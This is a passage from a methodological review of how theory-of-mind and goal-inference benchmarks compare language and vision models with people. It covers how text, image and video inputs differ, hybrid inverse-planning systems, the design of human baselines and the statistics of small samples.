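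Thinking about the observer can itself lead someone to avoid some detours. Dragan and Srinivasa showed people videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals and asked them to stop the video once they felt sure which it was. In 297 usable responses, moderately exaggerated paths did better than the direct path, but exaggerating more didn't help further. In a follow-up with 90 people, the most exaggerated path left viewers less confident than the moderate one, and some suspected that the dot was heading for neither goal. These results are a reason to avoid an eleven-step route across the campus, but they don't support choosing Shortest, since the direct path was harder to read than the moderate detours.

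Maps on which Hybrid is no longer than Shortest would separate the explanations better. The solved example was one of these, with six steps for each route. On such maps, a solver that favors short routes but understands the observer has no reason to prefer Shortest, provided that Hybrid is the clearer signal. Wang and colleagues don't break down the choices by how many steps Hybrid adds.

Another approach is to ask the model how an observer would see a robot's behaviour. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked GPT-4 this about 20 described situations. In one, a robot picks up a block that it must take to a location on its left or its right, then steps left, and GPT-4 is asked whether a human observer would find this legible. GPT-4's answers to the original versions resembled people's. Verma and colleagues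 then added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, and a new option, "Can't say", which they counted as correct. GPT-4 got one of the 20 right.

This is evidence that GPT-4 did not reliably track what an observer could know, and it is more direct than the evidence from the route choices. However, the scoring was strict. The prompt defined a legible plan as one from which the observer can identify the goal, so "No" is a defensible answer for an observer who sees nothing. When Verma and colleagues showed 20 people a blurred video of the block-carrying robot, 75% answered "Can't say" and 25% answered "No". They did not test people on the altered versions of the other 19 situations. GPT-4V answered that it could not see the robot in the blurred video, but it still answered the question about the observer incorrectly.

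All of these results come from 2023 models. GPT-5 did better than people on the newer tests in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, which included second-order goals, such as making one character believe that another believes something. These seemed about as hard as first-order goals for both the newer models and the human participants. GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. All the goals in these tests concerned beliefs about people and objects, such as which room someone was in, so GPT-5 did not have to show an observer what an agent wanted.

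## Text, still images and video: what each version tests

A test can present the same route as text, a still image or a video, and the format changes what the solver has to do before inferring the agent's goal. With written coordinates, the solver doesn't have to find the agent in a picture, and text can also state facts that a viewer would have to work out. So if a model does better with text, its vision may be weak, or the text may have given it more help.

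### The food-truck item in two forms

In the text version by Wang and colleagues, notes on what the student sees and remembers accompany each position. For the sample item described earlier, the list contains this information:

| Step | Position | In view | Seen so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,4) | Z | Z |
| 2 | (1,4) | Z | Z |
| 3 | (2,4) | Y | Z, Y |
| 4 | (1,4) | Z | Z, Y |
| 5 | (1,3) | Z | Z, Y |
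| 6 | (1,2) | X, Z | Z, Y, X |
| 7 | (1,1) | X | Z, Y, X |
| 8 | (2,1) | X, M | Z, Y, X, M |
| 9 | (2,0) | X, M | Z, Y, X, M |
| 10 | (3,0), takes M | X, M | Z, Y, X, M |

A picture of the same item shows roughly that the student stands on X's cell at step 8 and on M's at step 10, but it has a drawn line instead of step numbers.

```
     0    1    2    3    4
0    .    .    9    M    .
1    .    7    X    .    #
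2    .    6    #    .    #
3    Z    5    #    Y    #
4    1   2,4   3    .    .
```

With the picture alone, the solver has to check the eight cells around every position, notice that the student sees Y diagonally from (2,4), and keep a running list of trucks. It hardly needs the map if it has the notes. The route is Intermediate if the final list has fewer than four trucks. If the list has four, the route is Last when the student takes the last one listed and Previsited otherwise. The solver still has to know what each type implies about the student's preferences.

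A still picture also doesn't show the order of events unless the designer adds numbers or arrows. On a route that loops, the direction of travel can determine which truck came into view last, and therefore which answer is correct. A video shows the order, but the viewer has to remember it.

Wang and colleagues randomly assigned people to a text version or a version with images, and found no significant difference in accuracy, either before the solved example (t = 0.74, p = 0.46) or after it (t = −0.28, p = 0.78). This does not prove that the versions are equally hard. Before the example, the observed difference was 0.74 times its standard error, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.3 to 2.7 standard errors. The true difference could be nearly four times as large as the observed one, or in the opposite direction. To support a claim of equality, a researcher would have to decide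 beforehand the largest difference that counts as negligible, then show that the interval lies within that margin.

The separate tests for each group don't establish that images help people learn more from a solved example than text does. People who saw images improved significantly after the example (p = 0.008), while the improvement among people given text just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066). However, a direct comparison of the two groups after the example found almost no difference.

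Wang and colleagues describe the picture as an "extra image input", which suggests that the image version kept the text. If it also kept the notes, the task did not require working out visibility from the picture, and the comparison shows only whether adding a picture helps or distracts.

They tested GPT-4V on just 20 items because it accepted images only through OpenAI's website at the time.

| With images, 20 items | Favorite | Visible | Strict |
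|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GPT-4V's Strict score of 0.20 is close to the 0.21 that GPT-4 got from text on the full set. However, it reflects only four correct answers out of 20, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.44. The picture could have helped or hurt GPT-4V considerably, and this test could have missed it.

### A search through a home, with text, video or both

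Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, separated the inputs more systematically. They used a household simulator to make 134 videos of a person looking for everyday objects. A full video shows 36 actions on average. They wrote 600 questions about these searches, half about the person's goal and half about the person's beliefs. Each question has two options, one clearly more likely than the other. A solver gets the video, a text description of what is in the home and what the person does, or both.

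In one item, Emily walks into a kitchen, opens and closes a cabinet, and then walks toward either another cabinet or the microwave. The question is whether she is looking for a cupcake or a wine glass. The video shows her walking past a wine glass on a table. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the closed microwave and none in the cabinets. The cupcake is the better answer because she ignored the wine glass.

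The text and the video therefore do not contain the same facts. The text lists the contents of closed containers, which a camera cannot show. The video shows where things stand, which way the person is facing and what she passes. People score lower with only one version because each leaves out information that the other provides.

| Percent correct (guessing gives 50) | Text only | Video only | Both |
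|---|---|---|---|
| People, all questions | 82.5 | 68.9 | 93.0 |
| People, goal questions | 74.0 | 64.6 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4 or GPT-4V, all questions | 48.0 | 46.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4 or GPT-4V, goal questions | 34.0 | 46.3 | 34.7 |

The text-only scores are from GPT-4 and the others are from GPT-4V. The human scores come from 180 people answering a random sample of 120 questions. People needed both text and video most for the goal questions. On the simplest belief questions, they scored about 96% with text alone, the same as with both, so video would have appeared to add nothing in a test limited to those questions.

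GPT-4V's results on goals look odd at first, because it did worse with text and video than with video alone. The four types of goal question help to explain this:

- **True belief:** the person approaches a container that holds one of the two objects, having already passed the other. The object in the container is the likelier goal.
- **False belief:** the question adds that the person does not think this object is in the container. The other object is then the likelier goal.
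- **Updated belief:** the person opens a container and closes it without taking anything. The goal is something not yet seen.
- **Future actions:** one of the objects is further away, in a place that the person's current path could lead to.

On questions about an updated belief, GPT-4V scored 48% from video alone and 4% when it also had the text. GPT-4 scored 2.7% from the text. Each question had two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score of 4% means that GPT-4V consistently chose the wrong option. Jin and colleagues suggest that it assumed the goal had to be one of the objects in the container the person had just opened. The text listed those objects, which gave GPT-4V the information it needed to make this mistake. The video-only score of 48% therefore probably reflects guessing and doesn't show that GPT-4V reasoned better from video.

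The video condition was also harder for models than for people because Jin and colleagues gave the models only a few frames from each clip. Those frames can easily miss a person opening and closing a cabinet, so a low score is weak evidence of what a model could infer from the whole video.

### Hybrid systems that calculate the answer

Jin and colleagues also built a system, BIP-ALM, that splits the work between a language model and inverse planning. It answers a question in four stages:

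1. One program turns the video frames into a map of objects and their positions. GPT-4 turns the text into short formal statements, such as that an apple is in the fridge.
2. The system merges these into one record of the scene and the person's actions.
3. It turns the two options into two hypotheses, each with a goal and a belief.
4. A small language model estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. The system multiplies these estimates and compares the hypotheses.

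In simplified form, the comparison is:

odds of H₁ over H₂ = ∏ [P(action | H₁) / P(action | H₂)] × P(belief in H₁) / P(belief in H₂)

The symbol ∏ means the ratios for all the actions are multiplied together. The last fraction compares how plausible the two beliefs are, given what the person has seen.

Suppose someone opens a cabinet that contains a wine glass and closes it again. If the probability of closing it is, to use invented numbers, 0.05 for someone who wants the wine glass and 0.6 for someone who wants a cupcake, this action multiplies the odds that they want a cupcake rather than the wine glass by 12. The method makes it difficult to repeat GPT-4V's mistake, provided that the language model gives sensible estimates.

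With both inputs, the best version of BIP-ALM got 76.7% of all questions and 73.3% of goal questions right. Its language model was LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, which scored 50.3% when it answered the text questions directly. Jin and colleagues had trained the small model on 1,000 other videos from the simulator, which gave it an advantage over GPT-4V. Training alone does not seem to explain the gain, because a video model they trained on the same set, Video-LLaMA 2, still scored at the level of guessing overall.

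Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, kept this structure but used a much larger language model to estimate the actions. Training such a model is expensive, so they trained a small one and used it to correct the large one:

P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, trained(action) / P_small, untrained(action)

If training doubled the small model's probability for "walk to the cabinet", the formula also doubles the large model's probability for it, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. This combines the large model's general knowledge with what the small model learned about people searching in the simulator.

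With Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, this planner reached 81.3%, compared with 93.0% for people. A version with the smaller but newer Llama 3.3 reached 81.95%. Without the correction from the small model, the planner with the 405-billion-parameter model got 69.4% of all questions right and only 21% of those about an updated belief. The correction raised the score on updated-belief questions to about 76%. Fixing the mistake about closed cabinets therefore took both inverse planning and a language model that predicted people would leave behind what they were not looking for.

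On goal questions, the gap between the planner and people depends heavily on the input.

| Goal questions, percent correct | Text only | Both | Gain from adding video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0 | 88.5 | 14.5 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 58.7 | 73.3 | 14.6 |
| Planner with Llama 3.1 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 4.0 |

The planner nearly matched people when both had only text, but it fell further behind when people could also watch the video. Jin and colleagues noticed that BIP-ALM's list of formal statements does not preserve the direction a person is facing or the path they are on. The planner may have the same limitation, since Zhang and colleagues built on the same kind of record. This can't fully explain the gap, because BIP-ALM gained as much from video as people did, although it started from a much lower score.

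Zhang and colleagues also tested two language models that reason step by step before answering. From text alone, DeepSeek-R1 got 61.5% of all questions and 51.4% of goal questions right, and OpenAI's o3-mini got 55.6% and 46.8%. On questions about an updated belief, DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.0% and o3-mini 38.7%, far above GPT-4's 2.7% but still below chance. Both models date from early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Who Knows What* (2026) still uses the benchmark, along with the two-person test described next, to evaluate a newer system, PIP-ToM.

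### When the story is split between text and video

Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the items in *MuMA-ToM* so that the text and the video each give a different part of the story. They object that in Jin and colleagues' test, each input covers all aspects of the activity, so it is hard to tell which one a solver used. This is somewhat overstated, since only the text gives the contents of closed containers, but both inputs do include the person's actions.

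The 225 episodes involve two people in a simulated home. In some episodes, the text describes half of the events and the video shows the other half. In others, the two people talk, and the solver has to connect their conversation with the video. For example, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica directs him to a cabinet in the bedroom, but the video shows him finding no magazine there. The solver must decide whether Jessica, if she knew what was in the cabinet, was helping Kevin, hindering him or indifferent to his goal. She was hindering him, but the solver needs both the conversation and the video to establish that.

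The question has to specify what Jessica knew, because otherwise she might have been trying to help but been mistaken. Shi and colleagues ask about a belief, a social goal such as helping or hindering, or one person's belief about the other's goal. They fix the two that a question doesn't ask about, so that one of the three answer options is clearly best.

| Percent correct (guessing gives 33) | Belief | Social goal | Belief about a goal | All |
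|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| LIMP | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| BIP-ALM | 41.2 | 34.1 | 30.6 | 33.9 |

The human figures come from 18 people, who together answered 90 of the 900 questions. BIP-ALM did no better than guessing because it models only one person's goals and beliefs, so it cannot represent an attempt to mislead someone.

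LIMP is the hybrid system that Shi and colleagues built for this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro describes the actions in the video, and GPT-4o extracts the actions and speech from the text and merges them with Gemini's description. If Gemini outputs only that someone "grabs some object", GPT-4o can use the text to infer that the object was probably juice. GPT-4o then estimates how likely each action and remark would be under each hypothesis about the person's belief, social goal and belief about the other's goal. LIMP combines these estimates as BIP-ALM does, but it represents everything in ordinary language, so nobody has to design formal statements or train a model on them.

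Merging the accounts raised the accuracy of the recorded actions from 54.4% to 86.6%. But even nearly perfect recognition of the actions would have raised GPT-4o's score by only a few points. It scored 50.6% when it had to work from the frames and 53.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it the correct actions. LIMP without the planning step scored 55.3%.

The planning step added about 21 points, even though its estimates also came from GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues explain that a language model can more easily produce a lie for someone who wants to hinder a friend than recognise that someone is lying. Gelpí and colleagues found a similar result in their restaurant task, where GPT-4o's estimates of single moves were far more useful than its direct answers.

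### Bare action lists and rich descriptions

The wording of the text can matter as much as the choice between text and pictures. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed people animations of a player in a maze who wanted one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the keys might be in closed boxes. People rated how likely it was that statements about the player's beliefs were true, such as that the player thinks box 3 is empty. One group rated statements about the player's current beliefs, and another rated statements about what the player believed at the start.

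Ying and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, together with a picture or a video of the maze and one of two descriptions. The plain version listed the moves (three steps right, two down, one left). The rich version added which gems were behind which doors, how many boxes there were, whether any keys were visible, and that the last step led towards box 2 and away from box 3. In a third version, they also gave the model people's ratings of the other statements about the same scene. The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings and people's average ratings.

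| Model and input | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, picture and plain moves | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, picture and rich description | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| The same, with sample ratings | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, picture, rich description and sample ratings | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, video, rich description and sample ratings | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
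| Ying and colleagues' inverse planning model | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

GPT-4o had the picture in all three of its conditions, so the improvement from 0.28 to 0.48 came from the description alone. The phrase "towards box 2 and away from box 3" already supplies part of the inference about what the player believes, much like the notes on the student's view in the food-truck task. People did not get this description and had to notice the direction themselves. Replacing the picture with a video made almost no difference for Gemini, perhaps because the description already gave the order of the moves.

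Ying and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o's picture with a formal description of the maze in a planning language, keeping the rich description and the sample ratings. The correlation fell to 0.32 for current beliefs and 0.20 for initial beliefs, from 0.52 and 0.41 with the picture. Their main results give 0.59, not 0.52, for current beliefs with the picture. On either figure the model did better with the picture than with text, but the text was a kind of code that a reader has to decipher.

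### The same grid as characters and as a picture

*ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) came closer to changing only the format. It showed each grid once as text characters and once as an image, and kept the rest of the prompt nearly identical. Up to four agents move around the grid and pass on pieces of information, which only nearby agents can hear. In one task, an agent lacks two of four pieces and hears one of them from a neighbour, and the model is asked which agent it will approach next. Of the agents that have the last missing piece, it should choose the one to which it can offer the most new pieces in return.

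Before this question about intention, the solver answers a yes-or-no question about whether the agent heard its neighbour and another about what the agent still lacks. The table gives the results for the first and last questions in this task.

| Percent correct | Heard it? Text | Heard it? Picture | Whom next? Text | Whom next? Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0 | 14.2 | 41.2 | 26.2 |
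| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2 | 16.5 | 49.0 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.8 | 84.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| People | – | 98.3 | – | 85.0 |

GPT-4o and Claude did much worse with the picture than without it, while Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model, did much better with it on the first question. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that most models don't benefit from images and that the effect varies between models.

On the first question, a model that could not see the grid should get about half of the yes-or-no answers right, but GPT-4o got 14%. It probably misjudged the distance in the picture in a consistent way. The agent in this task is always close enough to hear its neighbour, and only the wording of the question varies, so a model that always judged the two to be too far apart would score close to zero, while one that always judged them close enough would score close to 100%. Because the task has no cases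 where the two are too far apart, Qwen2-VL-7B's 84.5% does not show that it could tell near from far. Its answers about intention did not improve with the picture either.

Some of the low scores may reflect models not giving their answers in the required form, rather than problems with vision or reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash may be an example, because its scores from text were uniformly low. It got between 8% and 15% of the yes-or-no questions right, and almost none of the questions about intention.

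People saw only the picture version, so comparing them with models given text changes both who takes the test and its format. On the hardest task for people, in which an agent wants to inform one neighbour without helping another, 73.3% of human attempts had all three answers right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 71.8% from text and 11.8% from the picture. Without people's scores on the text version, it is impossible to say how much of the difference between the model's two scores is due to its vision and how much to the text being easier.

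### What to hold constant

To measure the effect of format, a designer should first list every fact the answer depends on and check that each version contains it. For the food-truck task, these facts include the walls, the trucks, the order of the steps and how far the student can see. Facts that a solver could derive from these, such as which trucks were in view at each step, should appear in every version or in none, as should phrases like "away from box 3".

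Four versions of the food-truck task, using a character grid or a picture, each with and without the notes on what the student sees, would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the notes. If a model does worse with the picture even when it has the notes, the picture is causing difficulty. If it does worse without the notes in both formats, it has difficulty tracking what the student knows. Wang and colleagues' two versions cannot distinguish these cases. Asking a simpler question about the same picture, such as where the walls are, would help confirm the cause, provided the correct answer varies from item to item.

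All versions should use the same items and keep everything else in the prompt the same, including the question, the order of the options, the answer format and any solved examples. A comparison between twenty items with pictures and several hundred with text is weak even for a single model, because the twenty may happen to be easier or harder than the rest.

Video requires more decisions about what to give each model. In *SocialReasonBench* (2026), a test of social reasoning about filmed stories, some models got the video with sound and others got 32 silent frames. A ranking of the models would partly reflect this difference, so the paper emphasises how each model's accuracy changes across types of question. Shi and colleagues had the same difficulty, and gave one frame in every 20 to models that could not take video. Other researchers tile several frames into one picture, which changes the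 task again. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) avoids help from text by giving models only the video from a set of first-person recordings, with questions about goals, beliefs and actions. This makes the inputs more alike, but a model could still answer wrongly either because it missed an action or because it drew a poor inference from it.

For a route on a grid, the designer can use one frame per step, so that no move falls between frames, and show people the same frames at a fixed speed. People who can replay or pause the video have an advantage over a model that gets a few frames once. At least some people should answer each version the models answer, with random assignment, so that the human scores show how much harder one format is than another.

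## Testing the human comparison group

Once the task and its format are fixed, the human score still depends on which people take the test and how the researchers prepare them and combine their answers. Two careful studies can therefore report different gaps between people and the same model.

Some researchers don't test people and assume they would get everything right. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives an example of the problem. In a short story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Several language models correctly answered that she believes it contains chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, the models gave the same answer, which was now wrong. A later experiment found that people, who had been assumed not to make this mistake, also did worse on altered stories like this one, though not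 as badly as the models. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring human performance whenever possible. On the food-truck task, assuming perfect human scores would have increased the gap between people and GPT-4 from 27 points to 79.

### Seven comparisons

Two studies in the table have human data that matter here. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* presents LIRAS, a system that uses a language model to write a small model of each scene and then does inverse planning with it. The paper tests LIRAS on Baker and colleagues' food-truck scenarios and on mazes in which a player collects keys to reach a gem. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents EscherVerse, a set of 8,000 questions about real-world videos, including some about what a person in the video is trying to do.

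| Study | Who took part | What they answered | What the models answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, food trucks | 75 people, 44 with text and 31 with images | 6 items each, then 2 after a solved example | All 487 items, or 20 with images |
| LIRAS, mazes | 100 people, 20 for each of five sets of rules | 16 mazes each | The same mazes |
| LIRAS, food trucks | No new participants | Published average ratings only | The same scenarios |
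| Ying and colleagues, animated shapes | 200 people | 10 videos each, or 20 people per video | The same 100 videos |
| Gu and colleagues, real-world videos | 11 trained annotators | All 8,000 questions each | The same 8,000 questions |
| Jin and colleagues, search in a home | 180 people | A sample of 120 questions | All 600 questions |
| Shi and colleagues, two people in a home | 18 people | A sample of 90 questions | All 900 questions |

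### Ordinary participants or trained annotators

The 11 annotators in the EscherVerse study had helped build the benchmark, so they were not typical members of the public. Their guidelines covered the question formats and common mistakes. The models got no such list of mistakes, and they saw only 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, while the annotators watched the video itself. Both differences probably widened the 33-point gap between the average annotator and the best model.

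Fatigue may have narrowed the gap between people and models. Answering 8,000 questions at 30 seconds each takes about 67 hours, and few people stay equally careful for that long.

Gu and colleagues sensibly scored each annotator against a key built without that person's answers, and they used only the answers annotators gave before seeing anyone else's. A senior reviewer settled any remaining disagreement. This removes the most obvious circularity, but the annotators had all learned the same guidelines. If those guidelines led most of them to the same doubtful reading of a question, that reading could become the correct answer, and a model with a different reading would be marked wrong. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their human figures come from construction records and not from a study designed for the purpose.

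Trained annotators are a reasonable choice for testing whether a careful viewer can work out the answers to the questions, but their scores are a poor basis for claims about how well people in general read intentions.

### How many answers are enough?

GPT-4V got 4 of 20 food-truck items right under Strict scoring. A confidence interval shows which underlying success rates are compatible with a result like this. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

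[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.2 and n = 20, z²/n is 0.192, and the calculation goes as follows:

- The middle of the interval is (0.2 + 0.096) / 1.192, or 0.248.
- The distance to either end is 1.96 × √(0.008 + 0.0024) / 1.192, or 0.168.
- The interval therefore runs from 0.08 to 0.42.

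By the Wilson method, GPT-4V's true success rate on such items could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. The 6% to 44% given earlier comes from the exact binomial method, which is more cautious. If GPT-4V had scored the same 20% on all 487 items, the Wilson interval would be 17% to 24%. The textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is simpler but can give impossible results with few items. For example, GPT-4V chose a Hybrid route once in 20 attempts, and the formula gives a lower limit below zero for that rate.

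The human score is also uncertain. People scored 60% on GPT-4V's 20 items. If that means 12 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval is 39% to 78%. The larger group of people who saw images averaged 43% on their first six items and 67% after the solved example. Wang and colleagues don't specify which of these answers they used to calculate the 60%, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of items affected the 40-point gap with GPT-4V.

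Counting answers can also make a human sample look larger than it is. The 44 people with the text version gave 264 answers before the example, and 48% were right. These answers aren't independent, because someone who misunderstands the student's search rule will probably get several items wrong. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With six answers each and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.5. The 264 answers are then equivalent to about 106 independent ones, and the interval around the 48% widens from 42%–54% to 39%–57%.

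This correction matters even more for the EscherVerse annotators. Their 88,000 answers measure skill very precisely, but only for 11 people. A designer usually learns more about people in general by recruiting another participant than by giving an existing one more items.

Spreading people thinly over many items can leave some items with few or no human answers. There were only 264 text answers for the 487 food-truck items, so at least 223 items had no human answer in that version before the example. The answers are enough to compare average scores, but not to find out whether people and GPT-4 failed on the same items. The animated-shapes study by Ying and colleagues avoids this problem by collecting 20 answers for every video. In the LIRAS study, 20 people rated 16 mazes each, giving 20 ratings per maze in the 16-maze sets but only about 10 in the basic set, which has 32 mazes.

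### The same instructions and practice

In a fair comparison, people and models get the same information about the task, and the LIRAS study comes close to this. Its models got the instructions that participants read, plus the grid size and a list of the player's possible moves. Participants had a tutorial and a comprehension check, which could have taught them such details.

Practice is harder to match between people and models. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 each item in a separate conversation, so it could not learn from earlier items. People answered six items in a row, and some had already done the route-choosing task. They were therefore familiar with the food trucks before they saw the solved example, and part of their later improvement could come from practice. To check for this, the researchers compared people's earlier and later answers among the first six items and found no significant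 difference for text (p = 0.56) or images (p = 0.68). This is some evidence against a large practice effect, but three answers per person in each half are too few to reveal a small one.

People also saw only one solved example. They weren't tested with two or three, as GPT-4 was, so we don't know whether they would have learned more from the same help.

People and models can also be asked to answer in different forms. In the animated-shapes study, people picked one of 36 possible goals for each shape, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, had to list exactly ten goals with probabilities that added up to one. Ying and colleagues scored accuracy using the model's most probable goal, which makes the two kinds of answer fairly comparable, but the model had to list nine other goals even if it would otherwise have given only one.

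### Comprehension checks and exclusions

Participants in the animated-shapes study took a short quiz on how the shapes move and how to respond. Such a quiz tends to raise the human score, because people who have misunderstood the task either learn the rules or drop out. This is appropriate if the study is meant to test inferring intentions rather than reading instructions. But a model that misreads the instructions usually gets no chance to correct its misunderstanding, and all the resulting errors count against its score. A designer could give the model the same quiz and report its answers alongside its score.

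The quiz should cover the assumptions that the answer key depends on, such as the food-truck student's indifference to distance.

Exclusions after the test need more care. The LIRAS study excluded 13 people who had given high ratings to every gem. Participants rated each of four gems from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled the four ratings to add up to one, so someone who rated every gem 90 would get 25% for each. If 17 of 20 people give gem B 70% and the other three rate all four gems equally, the average for B is 63%, compared with 70% when those three are excluded.

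Such ratings may come from people who weren't paying attention, in which case removing them makes the average more accurate. But early in a route, several gems can be quite likely, and someone might reasonably rate each of them highly if the instructions don't say that a higher rating for one gem should mean lower ratings for the others. Excluding these people makes the group look more certain and more in agreement than it was. This can make a model appear more or less similar to people, depending on the model's own ratings. It is safest to set the exclusion rule before collecting answers, apply it to models as well, and report the results with and without the exclusions.

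### Average person, majority vote or best annotator

Researchers also have to decide how to combine people's answers into one score. In the animated-shapes study, the average person identified 78% of the goals. In an earlier test with different participants, Ying and colleagues took the most common answer for each video, which was right 97% of the time. Much of this difference is probably due to the scoring, though some may be due to the different samples. A model that scored 85% would do better than the average person but worse than the group's most common answers.

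Voting raises the score because it cancels out mistakes that people make independently. If a question has two options and each person has a 78% chance of being right, a majority vote of three people is right 88% of the time, and a vote of five is right 93% of the time. Voting lowers the score when most people share a misconception. On an item that 45% of people get right, the average individual score is 0.45 of a point, but a large group's vote will usually earn nothing.

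Comparing a model with the best person instead of the average has a similar effect. The EscherVerse annotators scored between 84.8% and 95.1%, with a mean of 90.6%. The best model scored 57.3%, about 28 points below the weakest annotator and 38 below the strongest.

Averaging helps models as well. The LIRAS study averaged three runs of each competing model because single runs varied more and did worse. Comparing one run of a model with the pooled judgment of 20 people therefore partly measures the benefit of pooling. For most claims about individual ability, the natural comparison is between a typical single run and the average person.

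A study that uses only published averages, as the LIRAS study did for the food trucks, can show how closely a model follows the group, but not how much people disagreed, whether the model falls within the normal range of individuals, or how a different exclusion rule would have changed the results. Reusing old data saves money and makes results easy to compare with earlier work, but researchers need the individual answers to examine these other questions.

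### When people disagree with the answer key

A human sample can also reveal problems with the test. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 items from each of nine existing tests of social and common-sense reasoning and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the answer keys 69.7% of the time. On one test, where people judge whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The key listed the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

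None of the nine tests uses routes on a map. Low agreement also does not always mean that the answer key is wrong. The food-truck key follows from the student's stated search rule, so it would still be correct if most people missed it. The criticism applies most clearly to matters such as humour or morality, where people's judgments are the only standard. It also applies to routes that are consistent with several goals.

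The paper makes five recommendations for tests that claim to measure whether a machine is human-like:

1. Compare models with data from real people, using samples large enough to replicate.
2. Compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread across a population, not only with the majority's answer.
3. Let each person express uncertainty, for instance with a slider, and compare the model's uncertainty with it.
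4. Start from a theory of the ability, including its parts and the behaviour that each part should produce.
5. Use rich tasks, and keep ambiguous items instead of removing those on which people disagree.

Majority votes hide the difference between a divided group and an uncertain one. A well-known photograph of a dress looks blue and black to some people and white and gold to others, but most individuals are sure of what they see. If half of the participants are certain that a walker wants A and half are certain that the walker wants B, a model that gives each goal 50% matches the group's split but not any participant's judgment. Asking each person for a rating shows whether the group is divided or its members are uncertain.

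But disagreement is informative only if people are answering the same question. The paper distinguishes items where the evidence leaves the answer open from items where people read the task differently. On a Last route, some people may rank the absent truck low because they think the evidence suggests the student prefers the chosen truck. Others may rank it low because they don't realise they can leave it unranked, so their answers aren't about the student's preferences.

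Keeping ambiguous items also affects the size of the gap between people and models. If designers remove every item on which people disagree, the human score rises towards 100%, and the test no longer covers the cases that people find hard. According to the paper, collecting good data on those cases is expensive. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works towards larger-scale comparisons of human and machine cognition.

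### Matching the answers or matching the process

A model and a group of people could both get 12 of 20 items right with as few as four correct items in common. By the definitions in Ying and colleagues' benchmarking paper, such a model would be human-level, because its accuracy is the same, but not human-like, because it makes different mistakes. A less accurate model could be more human-like if it hesitated and failed on the same items as people.

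Hu and colleagues distinguish between whether a model shown an action reaches the same judgment about someone's mind as a person would, and whether it uses the same kind of computation to get there. They compare this to multiplication. A program that looks up products in a stored table can give the same answers as a person who has learned to multiply, until someone asks for a product that isn't in the table. If its developers add each failed question to the table, its score rises even though its method stays the same. Hu and colleagues warn that companies may do something similar when they update a model on test items it got wrong, and recommend testing models that stay fixed and are open to inspection.

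Some researchers argue that tests of theory of mind should target the process of inferring mental states, because no list of test items can cover every situation in which people do this. One approach is to test the same principle in a different scene. In a test they describe, a system learns from scenes in which an agent saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. It then has to interpret an agent that goes through a hole in a wall instead of around it. The LIRAS mazes allow a similar check with human data, because the same maze appears under different rules. In one version a key opens a single door, and in another it opens every door of its colour. If people's judgments about the player's goal change with the rule and a model's do not, the model is probably not working out what the player could do with the key.

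Researchers don't know for certain what process people use. Hu and colleagues mention three candidates, without claiming to know which is right: working backwards from actions using a theory of how minds cause them, imagining what one would do oneself, and reading intentions directly from visible cues. A test for the human process therefore has to assume one of these accounts or find behaviour that they predict differently, as Baker and colleagues did with the gap in the wall.

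To test whether a model can label the goals in a particular set of recordings, it is enough to measure the accuracy of its answers on similar recordings and compare it with a human score. The claim that a model understands intentions as people do also implies that it will perform well with new maps and new rules, and equal scores on one set of items are weak evidence for that.

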